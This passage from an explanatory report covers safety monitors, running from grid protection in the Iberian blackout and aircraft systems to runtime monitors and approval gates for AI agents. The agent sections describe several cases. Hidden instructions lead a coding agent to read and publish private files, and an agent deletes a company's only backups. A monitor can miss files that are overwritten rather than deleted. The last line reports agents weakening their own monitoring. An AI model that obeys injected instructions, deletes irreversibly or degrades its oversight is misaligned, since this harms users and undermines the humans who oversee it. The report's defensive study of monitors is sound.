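Some of these disconnections were false interventions. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that the main grid at Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer tripped. That is within the normal European limit of 420 and well below Spain's limit of 435. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), some plants had protection set to trip below the voltage they were required to tolerate, and some tripped instantly instead of allowing time for a brief rise to pass. Digital Substation (2026) counts at least ten trips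 that did not comply with the requirements.

Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that level. Those plants could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect as soon as the grid reached its permitted maximum.

The grid had its own monitors, which disconnect customers when a shortage of generation makes the frequency fall. They worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the cause was high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, since lightly loaded lines tend to have a higher voltage.

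Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. The expert panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

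The panel identifies no single cause, and protection settings alone do not explain the blackout. Many renewable plants also adjusted their reactive power in proportion to their output instead of responding to the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. As at Moerdijk, each protection system enforced a limit on its own equipment, but keeping voltage within limits across the whole grid depended on equipment that the protection systems were disconnecting.

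The panel wants grid operators to check plants' protection settings, connect shunt reactors automatically, and keep the Spanish grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. It also recommends that plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. Spain's regulator had already changed the rules for this in June 2025. The panel's recommendations are not binding.

### Should monitors only advise?

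Some people conclude from accidents like these that a monitor should warn a human and leave the controls alone. The argument is strongest for the 737 MAX. If MCAS had only displayed a message, a faulty sensor would have produced a false warning, and 346 people would probably have survived. But the same change would not have helped in most of the other cases:

| Accident | Likely effect of a monitor that only advised |
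|---|---|
| 737 MAX crashes | Prevented: a false warning instead of a dive |
| Qantas flight 72 | Prevented: one more false warning |
| Washington Metro | None: the system did not detect the stopped train |
| Uber in Tempe | None: braking already depended on the human |
| Cruise in San Francisco | Unclear: nobody was on board to advise |
| Waymo in the power cut | Worse: waiting for human answers caused the delays |
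| Iberian blackout | Unclear: plants would have stayed connected longer, but at the risk of damage |

Advice can also fail in ways of its own, as it did at Überlingen, where one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

The engineers who repaired these systems mostly kept the interventions but restricted them. Boeing kept MCAS but added a second sensor and limited how strongly it could act, and Airbus kept the A330's stall protection but improved its algorithm. After the blackout, the panel recommended more automatic control because the voltage had risen faster than people could respond.

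Accident files can mislead people about whether monitors should intervene or only advise, because investigators study accidents that happened and seldom hear about those that a monitor prevented. If a monitor faced 100 otherwise fatal dives, prevented 98 of the crashes and mistakenly caused another crash, investigators would open three files, two on the dives it missed and one on the crash it caused. Someone who read only these files would think the monitor was useless or dangerous. Accident files also leave out the 13 pilots saved by Auto GCAS and the rear-end crashes avoided by automatic braking.

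Even an occasional harmful intervention can outweigh a monitor's benefit if the danger it guards against is very rare. Nobody has published a count of the stalls that MCAS prevented, and earlier 737s flew for decades without it.

The comparison can be written as a simple condition. Let r be the rate at which real dangers arise, d the share of them that an acting monitor averts, and w the share that a warned operator averts. Let f be the rate of false interventions and c the chance that one of them causes an equally bad accident. If false warnings do no harm, acting is better than warning when:

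r(d − w) > fc

Suppose a danger arises ten times in a million hours, and a monitor averts 95 per cent of cases if it intervenes but 55 per cent if it only warns the operator. Intervening then prevents four more accidents per million hours. If the monitor also intervenes wrongly once every 1,000 hours, or 1,000 times in a million hours, intervening is still the better choice as long as fewer than one in 250 of these false interventions causes an accident.

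Designers can improve a monitor by making its mistakes less harmful as well as less frequent. The A330's limits on the size and number of its commands made mistakes less harmful, and the redesign of MCAS made them both less harmful and less frequent. The delay that Uber added made mistakes less frequent, but it also meant that the car could no longer respond in time to a real emergency.

### Mechanisms and rates

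A good investigation can establish almost beyond doubt how an accident happened. For flight 72, Airbus fed the suspected false readings into an engineering simulation, reproduced the recorded movements of the tail, and showed that the pilots' inputs and turbulence could not have produced them. One such case is enough to prove that a design can fail in a particular way, and engineers can fix the design without knowing how often the failure would recur.

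The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash contains 89 findings, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that it lists nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the sensor's calibration, and the information and training that pilots received. Most of these factors were necessary for the crash, so no calculation can divide the blame between them. The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, warn in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that their reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose" than improving safety.

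Investigators also depend on what the people involved disclose. Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, so anyone who relied on that account would have recorded that the monitor worked.

Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often monitors fail. The investigators of flight 72 could at least count the hours flown, and found one such accident in more than 28 million hours on A330s and the closely related A340s. They concluded that the aircraft had met the certification guidance, which allows a failure of this severity no more than once in 10 million hours. But a single event is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion, so the true rate may have been above the limit.

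For most monitors, nobody collects even these figures, and milder failures often go unexamined. The same unit on the Qantas aircraft had sent false readings for half an hour in September 2006. The crew turned it off, mechanics tested it and found nothing wrong, and it went back into service. The ATSB considers this reasonable, since faults in single units are common and this one had not affected the flight. For power grids, the Iberian panel instead recommends that grid operators check whether the protection acted correctly after every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. Records of these checks would reveal wrong settings before they contributed to a blackout and show how often the protection intervenes unnecessarily.

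## Tests of monitors on learned controllers and AI agents

Engineers can check a braking rule line by line, but not a neural network that has learned to drive from examples. The network may pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Monitors suit such controllers because a monitor's proof does not depend on how the primary controller behaves. Researchers have tested monitors on learned controllers in simulated and real vehicles, and more recently on AI agents that act through software.

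### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors can be dangerous, and even a fully trained program can choose a bad action. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield, a monitor that checks each action against a safety rule before the program carries it out.

To compute a shield, engineers need the safety rule and a model of how each action can change the system's state. A program marks every state that breaks the rule as unsafe. It then also marks as unsafe any state in which every available action could lead to an unsafe state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions certain to keep the system in it.

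Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of squares towards a wall. It can travel up to three squares per step. Before each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or leave it unchanged. The program finds these unsafe states:

| Round | Unsafe states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 with no free squares ahead, or speed 3 with none or one | The robot hits the wall even if it brakes |
| 2 | Speed 3 with two free squares ahead | Braking to speed 2 uses both squares and leaves a state from round 1 |
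| 3 | None | The search ends |

If the robot is at speed 2 with four free squares ahead, accelerating would leave it at speed 3 with one free square. The shield therefore blocks acceleration but lets the robot brake or hold its speed.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. A learner that receives the usual reward after a replacement may keep proposing the unsafe action and be dangerous without the shield. Engineers can discourage this by penalizing each replaced action.

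The calculation needed to build a shield quickly becomes too large. A system described by ten quantities with 20 levels each has about ten trillion states. The shield also depends on its model, and Alshiekh and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation, where a model can match its surroundings much more closely than in the real world.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes shielding and Simplex switching as two ways to intervene while a system runs. A shield corrects single actions, while a Simplex monitor switches control to a backup controller until the danger has passed.

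### Simplex monitors around neural networks

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested two monitors on a neural network that drives a simulated car. Both monitors find obstacles by applying simple geometry to data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

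| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | 10 runs completed |
| Older monitor | No collisions, no runs completed | 1 run completed |
| New monitor | No collisions, no runs completed | 7 runs completed |

The monitored cars could not complete the route with an obstacle in their lane, because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped. No car hit the obstacle beside the lane, so stopping for it was a false intervention. The older monitor stopped for it in nine out of ten runs because it had no information about lanes. The new one gets the lane boundaries from the neural network and usually just releases the accelerator when an obstacle is in the next lane. Its completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

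Bansal and colleagues prove that the new monitor still protects against missed obstacles if the lane boundaries are correct. But the same network produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so one fault could corrupt both. Their calculation shows that in that case, the new monitor protects less well than the older one. Plant engineers face the same problem when two safety channels share a cause of failure.

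The design also lets the monitor send the driving program the constraint it is about to violate and request a new plan before braking. The neural network could not accept such requests, so the researchers tested this feature with a different driving program in another simulator. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. All these tests assume stationary obstacles and working sensors.

A monitor that works in simulation can fail on a real machine. Jäger and colleagues required their delivery robot to stay within 1 metre of its path, and injected faults that reversed its steering. In 4,000 idealised simulations, the monitor kept the robot within this limit by predicting its position just 0.05 seconds ahead. The real robot did not follow the model so exactly. Adding up the results for three sets of backup controllers on three circular tracks gives these totals:

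| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions | Violations of the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 metres |

With the longest prediction, all 70 interventions worked, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of about 4 per cent. The researchers then tested the monitor on a neural network trained to imitate recorded driving. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and no intervention lasted much more than a second. This result does not show how far the robot would have strayed without the monitor.

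In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) also used real machines. They ran a neural network and its monitor on one computer in isolated virtual machines, so that an attacker who took over the network could not alter the monitor. The network steered a small rover down a corridor. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 0.1 seconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

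Nesti and colleagues report individual runs, which show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. As a compromise, they kept the rover's side safety zones narrow, because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres across. In a second test, a neural network balanced a pendulum. The guarantee requires the monitor to predict one step ahead, but here it checked only the present state because the processor had little time to spare. They saw no failures from this omission, although the delivery robot shows that even a one-step prediction can be too short.

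A monitor can also enforce too few constraints. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and arrive before its fuel ran out. The simulation injected faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible raised this to 73 per cent and cut violations of restricted zones from 31 to 15 per cent. The main test used a planner with fixed rules, so it gives more evidence about the choice of constraints than about neural networks.

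### Why software actions are harder to monitor

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might run code, send emails or change a database.

Engineers cannot calculate a safe set for most agents because no equation of motion predicts an agent's next command or everything that command will affect. By comparison, a train's stopping distance follows from its speed and brakes. Many constraints on agents also depend on meaning. For example, whether an email leaks private information depends on what it reveals and who is allowed to know it.

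Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be unsafe. If it has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement, a monitor that stops it leaves the customer without a seat.

Defenders of rule-based monitors reply that programs can check many tool actions exactly. A monitor can read a payment's amount and recipient without sensor error, or list every file that a command would delete. It can also hold most commands until the check finishes, whereas a train keeps moving while its computer calculates. Blocking a command is therefore often enough to prevent harm from an agent.

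*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short programs that check the details of a tool call against a database before the call goes through. The programs prevented violations and also increased the share of tasks that agents completed, because the calls they blocked could have corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from similar checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. A check can help only if the agent makes errors that the check covers, so results may vary with the agent and the task.

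An exact check can also enforce the wrong rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for vetting tools, warns that a rule that always gives the same answer for the same input can still be wrong or incomplete.

### AgentSpec and a rule for deleting files

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that a monitor enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider. For example, a rule might require the user's approval before an agent transfers money to anyone outside the family.

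*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a rule about deleting files would be useful. An agent has to free up space on a nearly full backup disk. It finds a folder called "active" and assumes it holds unfinished backups, but the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete them and orders the deletion.

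An AgentSpec rule for this agent could have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to run a command |
| Condition | The command would delete files outside the agent's temporary folder |
| Response | Pause, show the user the list of files and ask for approval |

The monitor intercepts the command before it runs and detects that the backup folder is outside the temporary one, so it pauses the agent and prompts the user for approval. If the user refuses, the agent stops and the files are not deleted. If the command had cleared only the temporary folder, the monitor would have let it run without a prompt.

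A monitor that only searches for the usual delete command would miss a program that overwrites the files with empty ones. If the user misunderstands the folder's name in the same way as the agent, they would approve the deletion. A better condition would be whether another usable backup exists, which a program can check. The response could instead be to move the files to a holding area for 30 days, which makes a mistake reversible but frees no space unless the holding area is on another disk.

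Wang and colleagues tested their own rules on 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The rules flagged 91 per cent of attempts outside two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false intervention. That share would probably be much higher in ordinary work, which the test did not include. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the test provides no evidence about a deletion rule.

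In a second test, an agent controlled a simulated household robot. Some of its tasks were dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none of them, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules took only a few milliseconds.

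The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some protected only the configuration files named in the examples it was given, and one banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Newer models may write better rules, but someone still has to check for rules that are too narrow or too broad.

### Rules that cover several actions

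An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which hidden instructions led a coding agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing code are both normal parts of a coding agent's job.

According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most current defences check one tool call at a time and have no common way to express rules about sequences of calls. The paper expresses such rules in a formal logic and applies them to recorded agent runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the first paper's generic rules fired on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with these rules would raise about 293 false alarms for each harmful run. Rules written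 for one agent could be more precise, but someone would have to write a new set for each agent.

Blocking an action can also leave an agent unable to finish its task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the agent write a plan. A program checks the whole plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If the monitor later blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to find another way to finish the task. Across several sets of tasks, agents using this method succeeded 1.7 times as often on average as those using the best alternatives, and never violated the stated rules.

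### Deriving an agent's rules from its hazards

Doshi and colleagues use STPA to look for missing rules. In their example, an agent reschedules meetings and emails the people affected. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

The analysts start from what each person values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a delay is a loss too. From these losses the analysts derive requirements and then exact rules, with four possible responses:

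| Response | Rule for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Do not put event details in an email to someone who may not see them |
| Require | After changing an event, email every attendee |
| Allow | Send the first such email to each attendee without asking |
| Confirm | Ask the user before including private information |

The second rule covers an action that the agent might fail to take, which a monitor that only blocks commands cannot enforce.

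To enforce the first rule, the monitor must be able to identify private information. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool label its data, for example as public or private, and that the monitor prompt the user when a label is uncertain. The monitor can then check the rule exactly, but whoever assigns the labels must make the difficult judgement about what the data means. If a calendar labels the medical appointment as public, the monitor will allow the email.

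The researchers checked the rules in a simplified model, using a program that searches every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet tested the rules on a running agent.

Some analysts now use language models to carry out STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that does this, because an error in the tool's analysis could leave a hazard without a rule. The paper derives 29 principles for the tool, each linked to the code that enforces it.

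### Gates on infrastructure changes

Companies also use agents to manage cloud computing, where one command can delete a database or expose it to the internet. In a system built by He and Yu, each change must pass review by two, four or seven language models before it takes effect, with more reviewers for more dangerous changes. Reviewers have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change.

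He and Yu tested the gate on invented changes to computer systems, some based on patterns from real incidents. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, with five trials of each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full gate with varied models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

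The fixed rules could check the form of a request but not the evidence behind it. For example, they could not detect that a backup was the only usable one. A fixed rule that checked for other usable backups could have caught that case, so the comparison depends partly on how thorough the rules were.

The single-model panel did no better than an agent reviewing its own work, probably in part because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. But this panel used a small, fast model, while the full gate also used more powerful ones, so some of the full gate's advantage could come from better reviewers rather than more varied ones. In a separate simulation where the reviewers' errors were fully correlated, the full gate approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes.

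The 0.3 per cent figure is about two approvals in 600 trials. He and Yu designed the gate and also wrote and labelled the test cases, so it could do worse on real changes they did not anticipate. Most of the safe changes it rejects would only need another review, but rejecting a repair could prolong an outage.

The gate typically takes 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is acceptable for most database changes but would be far too slow for a car. The reviewers cannot make changes, and the agent needs the gate's approval to make them. This separation matters because agents can interfere with their safeguards. According to ABC News (October 2026), OpenAI has reported that some of its agents weakened their own monitoring.
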